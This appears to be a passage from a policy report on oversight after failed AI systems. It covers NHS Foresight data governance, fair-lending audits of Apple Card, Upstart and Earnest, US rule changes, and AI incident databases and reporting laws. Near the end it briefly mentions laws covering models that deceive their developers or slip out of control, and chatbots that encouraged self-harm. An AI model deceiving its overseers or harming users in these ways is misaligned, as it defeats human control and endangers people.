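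Foresight, whose official title mentioned the pandemic, had got this far under an umbrella agreement for research on heart disease and Covid-19. The health minister Merron (2025) explained in *NHS*, a written answer to parliament, that independent advisers had reviewed the agreement eight times between 2020 and 2022, and that a group representing GPs had advised on it twice. After that, an individual project needed approval only from the programme's own board and the NHS representative who sat on it. Merron's second answer, *Medical Records* (2025), lists 71 projects, none of which the independent advisers had reviewed individually.

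The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) accuses Health Data Research UK, the charity that led the programme, of deciding for itself how to use patients' data. That gives the charity too much of the blame, because no project could go ahead without the NHS representative's consent. NHS England had told the public that GP representatives would review applications for GP data, and its own representative could have insisted on that review for Foresight.

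### Which safeguards worked

The most effective safeguard was physical control. The Royal Free had sent its records to a company, but Foresight's researchers had to work inside a secure NHS computing environment. King's College London said the model and the data were both under strict NHS control. When NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025, the researchers lost access to the model and had no copy elsewhere. Even medConfidential accepted that this removed the urgency. Physical control matters because nobody can reliably delete one person's record from a model after training, a problem ZME Science also raised.

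Streams was only part of the reason the health service moved towards secure environments. The move followed several disputes, including one over a national plan to collect GP records that collapsed in 2021.

Other protections were weaker. The NHS had removed names, addresses and birthdates, but each person's medical events remained linked. medConfidential points out that the dates a woman gave birth to three children are probably unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her history. The GP data excluded people who had refused to share their GP records, but the refusal did not cover hospital visits or vaccinations.

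Independent review worked only after the dispute. According to its published minutes (2025), NHS England allowed no new projects under the umbrella agreement and sent those still awaiting approval to its Advisory Group for Data. medConfidential reports that the group did not support most of them at first, although the programme's board had already approved them. The group supported eight after the researchers revised their applications. Reviewing every project separately would have made a difference. But 61 earlier projects were still using data in June 2025, and medConfidential knew of no investigation into them.

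### What the authorities decided

The ICO looked into Foresight after a complaint from the BMA. The only detailed account of the result is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the project's leaders. It reports that the ICO found NHS England, not the charity, responsible for the data, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the investigation report does not seem to be public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 the regulator also withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from someone who had requested it.

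This is a step back from 2017, when anyone could read what the Royal Free had done wrong and what it had promised to change. If medConfidential's account is right, the regulator has accepted that a model able to predict illness in general can fall within a promise about Covid, and other researchers cannot see its reasons.

Foresight was still on hold in the second half of 2026. In an August preprint quoted by medConfidential, its researchers said they had trained several versions of the model and tested the predictions before the pause, but had exported no results. Outsiders still can't check the suggestion, made in publicity in 2025, that the national model could help save lives. An earlier version, trained at two hospital trusts, did produce published findings. According to medConfidential, the team has never asked the Advisory Group for Data to review the national project. A review would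 be the simplest way to find out whether independent reviewers consider it a Covid project.

The government has since changed some of the rules. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026), a paper for NHS England's board, explains that the health secretary issued directions in February 2026 on using GP data for "consented research". The directions should help studies whose participants have agreed to take part, but Foresight used the records of people who had not been asked.

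In October the government also accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare and introduced monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their use, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026). This monitoring should also cover a product's withdrawal. If companies had to give the regulator their known errors and test cases before withdrawing a product, findings like those in IBM's slides would still be available to whoever checks the next one.

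## Fair-lending checks at Apple Card and Upstart

Lenders rarely announce that they have abandoned a lending model, and only two of the 61 cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues found were in finance. The best evidence on credit therefore comes from models that lenders kept using after critics accused them of discrimination, especially those behind Apple Card, a credit card, and Upstart, an online lending platform. Neither is clearly a failed deployment, since a regulator cleared Apple Card and nobody established that Upstart had broken the law. Unlike hospital software, any lending model was already subject to decades of anti-discrimination law.

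### What lenders had to do

Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in the 1970s, American lenders typically asked a woman for a male co-signer. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the act barred lenders from basing decisions on sex or marital status, and later on race, religion and other protected characteristics. A lender must also tell applicants why it refused them, but it doesn't have to explain a low credit limit or a high interest rate to those it accepts.

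For decades, the act's implementing regulation, Regulation B, also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. Deciding whether a lending model has an unlawful disparate impact involves three questions.

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
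3. Could a less discriminatory alternative serve that need?

A lender could therefore defend a model with a large approval gap if no fairer model would do the job. Suppose it has two candidates, which it tests on 2,000 past borrowers and then on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions about past borrowers | 1,700 (85.0%) | 1,696 (84.8%) |
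| White applicants approved | 600 | 600 |
| Black applicants approved | 480 | 552 |
| Approval ratio, Black to white | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Model B might leave out a variable, such as the ranking of the applicant's college, that adds little to the prediction but lowers many Black applicants' scores. If the lender chose Model B, it would make four more mistakes among 2,000 borrowers and approve 72 more Black applicants. If the number of mistakes Model A made varied by more than four from one test sample to the next, the lender would struggle to argue that it needed Model A.

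Real choices are harder because the fairer model may be less accurate, and neither courts nor regulators ever specified how much accuracy a lender had to give up. Upstart and its critics eventually disagreed on this point.

### How New York tested Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card in August 2019, with Goldman making the lending decisions. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Within days Goldman raised both wives' limits and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing.

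The New York State Department of Financial Services already supervised Goldman's bank and regularly examined state-chartered banks for discrimination. It read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. Its analysts used regression to estimate whether sex was linked to the outcome after accounting for other differences between applicants.

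In March 2021 the department reported finding no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Goldman could also explain its decision about every person who had complained to the department, using factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their money often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

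This is good evidence that Goldman did not treat women worse than men with the same records, but weaker evidence that no fairer model was available. If women tend to have thinner credit records because lenders named their husbands on the mortgage, comparing men and women with identical records will not reveal the resulting gap. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. But it published no regression results and described no search for an alternative model, so outsiders cannot check its calculation or whether a different model would have given women more credit.

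### What Apple Card customers could find out

The department was more critical of how Goldman had treated customers who wanted an explanation. The bank could explain its decisions to a regulator, but it had left customers confused. The law required reasons only for refusals, so it did not help customers who were approved with a disappointing limit.

Apple's website now lists the kinds of data Goldman used to set credit terms. In June 2020 the companies also introduced a programme that gives some rejected applicants steps to follow, such as paying off overdue balances, and approves those who succeed. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. These changes are useful, but the companies made them voluntarily. They also apply to only one product, and a customer of another bank still has no right to learn why a limit is low.

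The investigation also revealed that, for some months after the launch, Goldman let certain applicants with little or no credit history offer their record of buying Apple devices as extra evidence. Goldman ended the experiment after concluding that the data did not make its predictions more accurate. The department found nothing unlawful about it. Other lenders may have run and dropped similar experiments, but without an investigation they have no reason to disclose them.

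### Why Upstart accepted a monitor

Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and banks and investors use the results to approve and price loans. The model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that this made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or largely Hispanic colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, and Democratic senators wrote to the company and other lenders about the practice.

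That December, Upstart agreed with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results. Statisticians from two other firms joined the team. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, describes how the arrangement began and ended.

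Before testing started, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that the average for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group matched the average for the rest. Public pressure and negotiation led to these changes. Because the changes came before the tests, the tests cannot show how the original model would have performed.

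### What the monitor measured

The monitor first checked for proxies, which are variables that predict repayment largely because they reveal a person's race, sex or age. It found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy. But machine learning models combine variables internally, and the monitor's method could not rule out that some combination acted as a proxy.

The monitor then compared approval rates. An approval ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives, a stricter threshold than American employment regulators' rule of thumb of 0.80. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90, in both the 2021 and 2022 data. No gap in interest rates was large enough to trigger a search. The monitor deliberately did not adjust its calculation for applicants' creditworthiness, because a fairer model might measure creditworthiness differently. New York, by contrast, compared men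 and women with equivalent credit characteristics.

Upstart told National Mortgage News, in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, that the approval gap was an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality. The monitor partly agreed, because it had often seen gaps of this size in other lenders' models. The gap alone did not show that Upstart had broken the law, so the result depended on whether a fairer model would work.

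### Two alternative models

The monitor trained many versions of Upstart's lending model with different combinations of variables and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of them, Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
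| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor decided how much extra error to accept by measuring how uncertain the existing model's score was. It divided past loans into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. From the variation between the five results, it estimated a 68 percent chance that repeating the exercise with new data would give an average error within 10 points of the original. It then treated any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's as good enough, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

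Two further tests favoured Model 2 or models like it. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default, so the extra approvals were unlikely to leave people with loans they could not repay. In a separate experiment, an alternative model that had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later ones. That result is tentative because the monitor had to use a simplified version of Upstart's model and had used some of the later data to design the alternative.

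The profit figures are also uncertain because they are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitor's tests suggested that the model overestimated defaults. Upstart itself would have gained from either alternative, because it earns a fee on every loan.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. If a product changes more than once a year, annual audits will keep producing advice about old versions. The monitor responded sensibly by asking Upstart to run the same tests on each new version.

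### When must a lender switch?

Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and stronger testing before every update, but it rejected the 10-point range and any range calculated that way. It preferred to test two models on the same loans and measure the difference in error directly. It argued that it could not accept even modest losses of accuracy because it depended on money from banks and investors.

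Upstart had the better method for finding out which model was more accurate. A sample of unusually unpredictable loans raises the error of both models, and comparing them on the same loans cancels this out. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing, which should not determine how much accuracy a business can give up. The monitor estimated that 15 test results instead of five would have narrowed the range from 10 points to about 5.

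But a real difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart had optimized its existing model for its chosen measure, so most alternatives would score at least slightly worse. A company that rejects every model with a slightly worse score will rarely adopt a fairer one, however carefully it searches. The monitor warned that its testing could then become "window-dressing", which is close to Frimpong's idea of paper compliance.

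A fixed tolerance would have been easier to defend than either position. The monitor knew of lenders that accept a fairer model unless accuracy falls by more than a set amount, such as 5 percent. It suggested using the same limit that would make a lender rebuild a model whose accuracy had declined. The public reports omit the total error of Upstart's model as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether an increase of 4.8 points is large or trivial, or judge where Upstart's limit should have been.

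The arrangement ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart said its approach could substantially narrow approval gaps, but the monitor had not checked this. Upstart had also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which federal rules allowed lenders to design for disadvantaged groups. The programme would have offered lower rates to some borrowers based on where they lived, but the civil rights groups and the monitor declined to work on it.

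### Who has used the results

The monitor's lasting contribution is probably its published method. Many lenders already tested their models for discrimination, but few had publicly described their methods or let outsiders see the tests applied to a real model. Relman Colfax says that researchers, a federally commissioned study of property valuation and several advocacy groups have cited the reports, and that some private companies have used them to improve their own checks. It does not name the companies, so nobody can verify whether the method has changed a lending decision elsewhere.

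The final report also asked regulators to routinely examine lenders' tests and to explain which methods they considered acceptable, including how to choose between a more accurate model and a fairer one. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction.

### The consumer bureau since 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and supervises many lenders. The Trump administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff, but a federal appeals court blocked the cuts in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September, a judge ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Two other judges had reached similar conclusions.

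The courts have therefore kept the bureau open but have not set its priorities. On 22 April 2026 it published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Lenders still may not discriminate deliberately and must still give reasons for refusals, but federal credit regulation no longer requires them to look for a less discriminatory model.

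The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes run by for-profit companies, and the bureau has withdrawn its 2020 guidance on designing them, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. Upstart and its critics had discussed narrowing its approval gap with a fairer model or a special programme. Adopting a fairer model is now largely voluntary under federal rules, and a special programme is harder to offer.

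The bureau has a serious legal argument. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the bureau takes this phrase to mean the reasons for a decision, not its effects. Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact. Winthrop also expects the change to reduce banks' compliance costs and their risk of being sued. The Upstart dispute somewhat supports this practical argument, because a cooperative company and an expert monitor spent years on the old standard without agreeing on what it required.

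But that uncertainty was also a reason to issue clearer guidance, as the monitor had asked. The bureau's economic case is thin. It admitted that it often lacked the data to quantify the rule's costs and benefits, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first on 27 May. The plaintiffs include SolasAI and BLDS, the statistics firm that worked on the Upstart tests, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Both firms sell discrimination checks to lenders, so they have a financial interest in the outcome as well as expertise. If lenders stop paying for these checks, some of the skill behind the Upstart reports could disappear.

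The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where the bureau may well win. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations brought the second case on 29 October. Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which negotiated the Upstart agreement (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

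### New guidance on bank models

Banks also have to control model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. On 17 April 2026, the three main banking regulators replaced the 2011 federal guidance on managing this risk with a version that puts more emphasis on how risky each model is. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

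There is a reasonable case for the change, since a small bank with a few simple models does not need the controls of a national one, and examiners have limited time. But a bank's size is a poor guide to the risk of its models. A small bank that buys its lending model from an outside company is less able to test it on its own customers, much the same problem a small hospital has when it buys a sepsis model.

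The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning models, so it would still apply to one that predicts defaults. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

The regulators also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The Upstart monitor had cited it to support the principle that a lender should replace a variable if a comparably predictive one would be less discriminatory. The bulletin was one of the few official statements that applied this principle directly to credit models. As with the federal label for hospital prediction tools, regulators have removed a check on AI without showing that something else serves the same purpose.

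### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

States can still act under their own laws. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the office accuses the company of failing to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied breaking the law.

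Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders).

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, also alleges that refused applicants could get the wrong explanation. Employees chose reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the college-related factors in the model. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. In other cases, the software failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work one out without knowing how the model had reached its decision. If these allegations are right, the duty to give reasons protected applicants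 less than it appeared to, because they had no way of knowing that a plausible reason was false.

Earnest must now test its lending models for discrimination every year and after significant changes. It must keep an inventory of the models, with their training data, settings and test results, and be able to confirm that each reason it gives for a refusal is accurate. It must report to Massachusetts until about mid-2029, and the state can demand the underlying data on customers there. Massachusetts can enforce these requirements in court, whereas Upstart could decline its monitor's advice.

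The settlement is weaker on the question that divided Upstart and its monitor. It does not set a maximum approval gap or specify how much accuracy Earnest must give up to reduce a gap. Earnest is also allowed to do all the testing itself, and the state must keep the company's confidential information private, so the public may never see the results.

The 2026 federal rule weakens the state's position but does not eliminate it. The settlement requires Earnest to comply with ECOA and Regulation B, which are now less strict, but it also names Massachusetts consumer protection law. The state had argued that using the college default rate was unfair under that law as well as discriminatory under federal law. A similar case today would have to rely mainly on state law.

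Earnest may not use college default rates or college rankings in any of its models, including those for borrowers outside Massachusetts. Borrowers in states with less active attorneys general therefore get some protection too, but only when they apply to Earnest.

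## Incident records of AI failures

An incident record should let people at other organizations check whether their systems have the same fault. The lender Earnest must document its lending models for the state of Massachusetts, but much of that information may stay private, so other lenders can learn little from it.

### What a record should contain

A useful record identifies the system and its version, since a hospital running the second Epic sepsis model learns little from a fault in the first. It describes the conditions of use, such as who saw the output and how they could act on it. It also states the harm, the cause and the correction. The cause is usually the hardest to find, and it matters most to someone who runs a different product.

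The OECD's proposed common format for reporting AI incidents, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory items include a description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, and how the AI system was involved. The optional items include the system's name and version, the date, the steps needed to reproduce the fault, and any action taken.

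This is reasonable because anyone can submit a report, and someone harmed by software rarely knows its version number. But an agency reporting on its own system does know it, and countries that adopt the format could require agencies to fill in these items. Some facts come out only later, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency that could investigate after the first report.

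Aviation is the usual model for AI incident records. After a serious accident, investigators who do not work for the airline examine the wreckage and flight recorders, establish the sequence of events and recommend changes. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database to give AI a similar shared record of failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that people in aviation report failures because they trust the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them.

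Aviation's records have gaps too. Investigators had published final reports on only 57 percent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, according to figures in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). In interviews, pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discouraged reporting. Aviation's main advantage over AI is that its investigators have a right to the evidence, while the two best-known AI incident records depend mostly on newspapers.

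### Two collections of news reports

People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

The editors added 148 of those incidents between May and July. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, sorted them by theme in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, while public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions together made up only 8. Some of the incidents were old, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that took about five years to enter the database.

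The OECD's monitor is much larger and almost fully automatic. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an "incident" if AI led to harm, a "hazard" if it plausibly could, or neither. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify the information, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The system stops adding articles to an event after four days, so a court ruling or inspection report that comes out months later may end up in a separate entry.

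The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, but that total includes entries that don't describe a system going wrong. The entries on its front page that week included a UN official's call for regulation, a theoretical paper on overreliance on chatbots and a television interview with the head of Anthropic, all of which were hazards under the monitor's rules.

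The models also make obvious mistakes. In May 2026 the monitor recorded the FDA's approval of a sepsis warning system that had reportedly cut deaths by nearly 20 percent. The OECD's *FDA Approves AI System for Early Sepsis Detection, Reducing Mortality* (2026) explains the entry by saying that the event involved harm, "in this case, reduction of harm". A human editor would probably have caught this, but the AI Incident Database could not process so many articles by hand.

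### Medical device reports and recalls

American law requires companies to report problems with medical devices, so these records do not depend on the press. A manufacturer must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year on devices of all kinds and makes them searchable in a public database called MAUDE. It separately publishes recalls, in which a company corrects or removes a product.

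In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the MAUDE reports on about 950 devices with AI functions that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reports were not good enough to assess whether such devices were safe and effective. The reporting system is suited to failures such as a pump stopping or a wire breaking. But a model that has become less accurate because the patient population has changed still produces a score, and a doctor who sees one wrong score has little reason to report a malfunction.

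Recalls give a clearer signal, since someone has decided that a product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, which suggests that many faults were present from the start and that testing before release could have found some of them. The other 890 devices may also have faults, since a company can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has noticed.

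Reports about TruDi, a navigation system that helps sinus surgeons see where their instruments are, show how hard it is to establish what caused an incident. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries since the maker added AI to the device, compared with fewer than ten before. The reports are unconfirmed, and more surgeons may have been using the device by then. The AI Incident Database later added an entry about a patient who had a stroke during an operation with TruDi in May 2023, but the entry is based on a lawsuit's allegation rather than an engineering finding.

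Device reports also don't cover the many hospital prediction tools that fall outside the FDA's device review. The maker of the newly approved sepsis system must now report serious problems, but the makers of those tools don't have to, even though a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous whichever tool was used.

### Three failures in the records

The table shows what a reader new to the subject would find in the incident records of three failures from earlier sections. The OxRec column describes the OECD monitor's entry, and the other two columns describe entries in the AI Incident Database.

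| | OxRec | Epic sepsis model | Robert Williams's arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Named, no version | Named, no version | Supplier named, no version |
| Conditions of use | Dutch probation service, since 2018 | One Michigan hospital | Detroit police, wrongly coded as fully automatic |
| Harm | Possible violations of rights | Alleged harm to patients | Wrongful detention |
| Cause | "Errors in formulas and data" | High error rates, unexplained | In the attached articles |
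| Correction | Suspension | Revised model | Legal settlement |

The OxRec entry is the least useful. Its AI-written summary, in the OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm*, mentions that the tool underestimated risks but not that it also overestimated some. It also omits that the software had swapped two formulas, so a developer in another country who read it would not know to compare their own code with the published research. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid explained the swap even in its short press release.

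The AI Incident Database does not appear to have an entry for OxRec. The Dutch Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in use" in December 2025. By mid-February, officials had changed the status to "in development" without giving a reason.

Incident 123, on the Epic model, is a better record. Its six reports, including one on Epic's overhaul of the model in 2022, show readers that the model did badly and that the company responded. The database's own fields do not explain why the model performed poorly. They also list alleged harm to patients, and the OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021) goes further by describing the harm as "realized". The Michigan researchers measured the model's accuracy but did not establish that anyone became sicker because of the model.

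The record of Williams's arrest is the most informative of the three, but only for someone who reads past the summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 74* has 11 reports. One of them, an archived *New York Times* article, describes how the shop's loss-prevention investigator sent the video to the police and a state police examiner ran the search five months later. Another covers the 2024 settlement. A police chief elsewhere could learn from these reports that officers had relied too heavily on a match.

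The database's fields for the same incident could mislead that police chief. One field lists the system's autonomy as "high", meaning that no human was involved, although people handled every step after the search. Another dates the incident to 30 January 2020, but Michigan Public (2020) reported that Williams left custody on 10 January. A researcher who counted incidents by their coded fields would classify this case as a fully automatic failure and might recommend adding a human check, although Detroit already had one.

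Even the role of AI is disputed in the later Detroit arrest of LaDonna Crutchfield. The title of the OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) presents the software's error as fact, but according to the summary, the police contest this.

### Do these records measure anything but news?

Critics of press-based records argue that they mostly reflect what journalists find interesting. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that news coverage favours stories that are novel, emotional or involve a death, so technical faults tend to go unrecorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, adds that the databases over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that newspapers will cover fewer individual failures as AI becomes routine, which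 would make the record look better even if AI were no safer.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count combines: how often harm is reported, how much the systems are used, and how often use causes harm. If recorded harms double from 100 to 200 while use triples, the rate of recorded harm per use falls by a third. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report each case, the true number of harms has not changed.

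Their own test shows how much the counts depend on the method. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold rise. Of the 12, six were about individuals, three were safety tests, and three covered large groups of users. The count tripled if only the entries about individuals are included. With the large groups included, the estimated number of harms in 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, at least five thousand times the 2024 count.

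The case for keeping these records is that the owners of failed systems would not publish the information themselves. Like Frimpong, McGregor blames the fear of lawsuits. He cites a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Without newspaper archives, the public would know almost nothing about IBM's unsafe cancer recommendations.

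Editors can also correct some of the bias. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press and added cases that foreign media had ignored. The additions made Kosovo look like a centre of AI harm in mid-2026, a reading he warns against, but they also preserved reports that would otherwise be hard to find.

The critics are right about the statistics. A rising total in either database is not evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, nor is a falling one evidence that oversight works. The AI Incident Database is still valuable as an archive, and its Williams entry is better than anything Detroit has published about its audit of past cases. The database's editors could make it more useful by linking official investigations to the entries, as the OECD plans to do with court rulings and regulators' decisions.

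McGregor's advice to companies would help outsiders less. He recommends that they collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make the company's own products safer, but a competitor whose product has the same fault would learn nothing.

### What the law now requires

Mandatory reporting could reveal failures that no journalist has heard about. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in policing or to decide who gets credit, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers only the most advanced models.

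| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | National authorities | EU AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
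| Position in late 2026 | Main high-risk rules postponed | Duty in force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's definition is much narrower. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

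None of the three failures in the table would have had to be reported in California. OxRec might have had to be reported in Europe, because predicting reoffending is a high-risk use and the errors may have affected people's rights. But the reporting deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, and the probation service did not know about the swapped formulas for seven years. A reporting duty therefore depends on organisations testing their systems well enough to find errors.

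The public will also see little of what companies report. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. California exempts the reports from its public records law but must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York's narrower law also takes effect in 2027. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, which would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting.

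McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because they already have procedures for collecting reports of them and companies are less resistant to reporting them. This is politically realistic, but it would leave out most of the failures that have harmed people in welfare offices, hospitals and police stations, because failures like Robodebt and OxRec involved no attacker.

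No report under either law is yet publicly known to have changed a later decision about an AI system. The press-based records have had slightly more visible influence. The OECD drew on the AI Incident Database in designing its reporting format, which in turn led to work on international standards. One of the articles filed under Williams's arrest is about Teaneck, a New Jersey town that banned police facial recognition in 2021, citing bias. Publicity about wrongful arrests may well have influenced the town, but nothing suggests that its officials consulted the database.

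## Which kinds of oversight lasted, and why

Incident databases have lasted, but nobody can yet name a time they changed a decision about an AI system. Much of the other oversight described so far is in a similar position. The table applies the four questions from the first section to sixteen arrangements that resulted at least partly from failed or disputed systems.

"Self-description" covers documents that a system's owner or maker writes about it. These fit none of the four kinds of oversight well, because nobody independent has to examine the system. In the "Binding?" column, "partly" means officials must cooperate or respond but need not follow the advice.

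| Arrangement | Kind | Still running? | Binding? | Used on other systems? | Found or stopped a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch inspectors' method for examining algorithms | Audit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, in OxRec |
| Hospitals' own tests of sepsis models | Audit | Yes, unevenly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upstart monitor's tests | Audit | Ended 2024 | No | Reportedly | Found a fairer model, not adopted |
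| Earnest's yearly tests | Audit | Until about 2029 | Yes | All its lending models | Not public |
| Royal Free's undertaking | Data governance | Ended by 2019 | Yes | No | None known |
| Secure computing for NHS research | Data governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Made Foresight's pause effective |
| Press-based databases | Incident record | Yes | No | Yes | None known |
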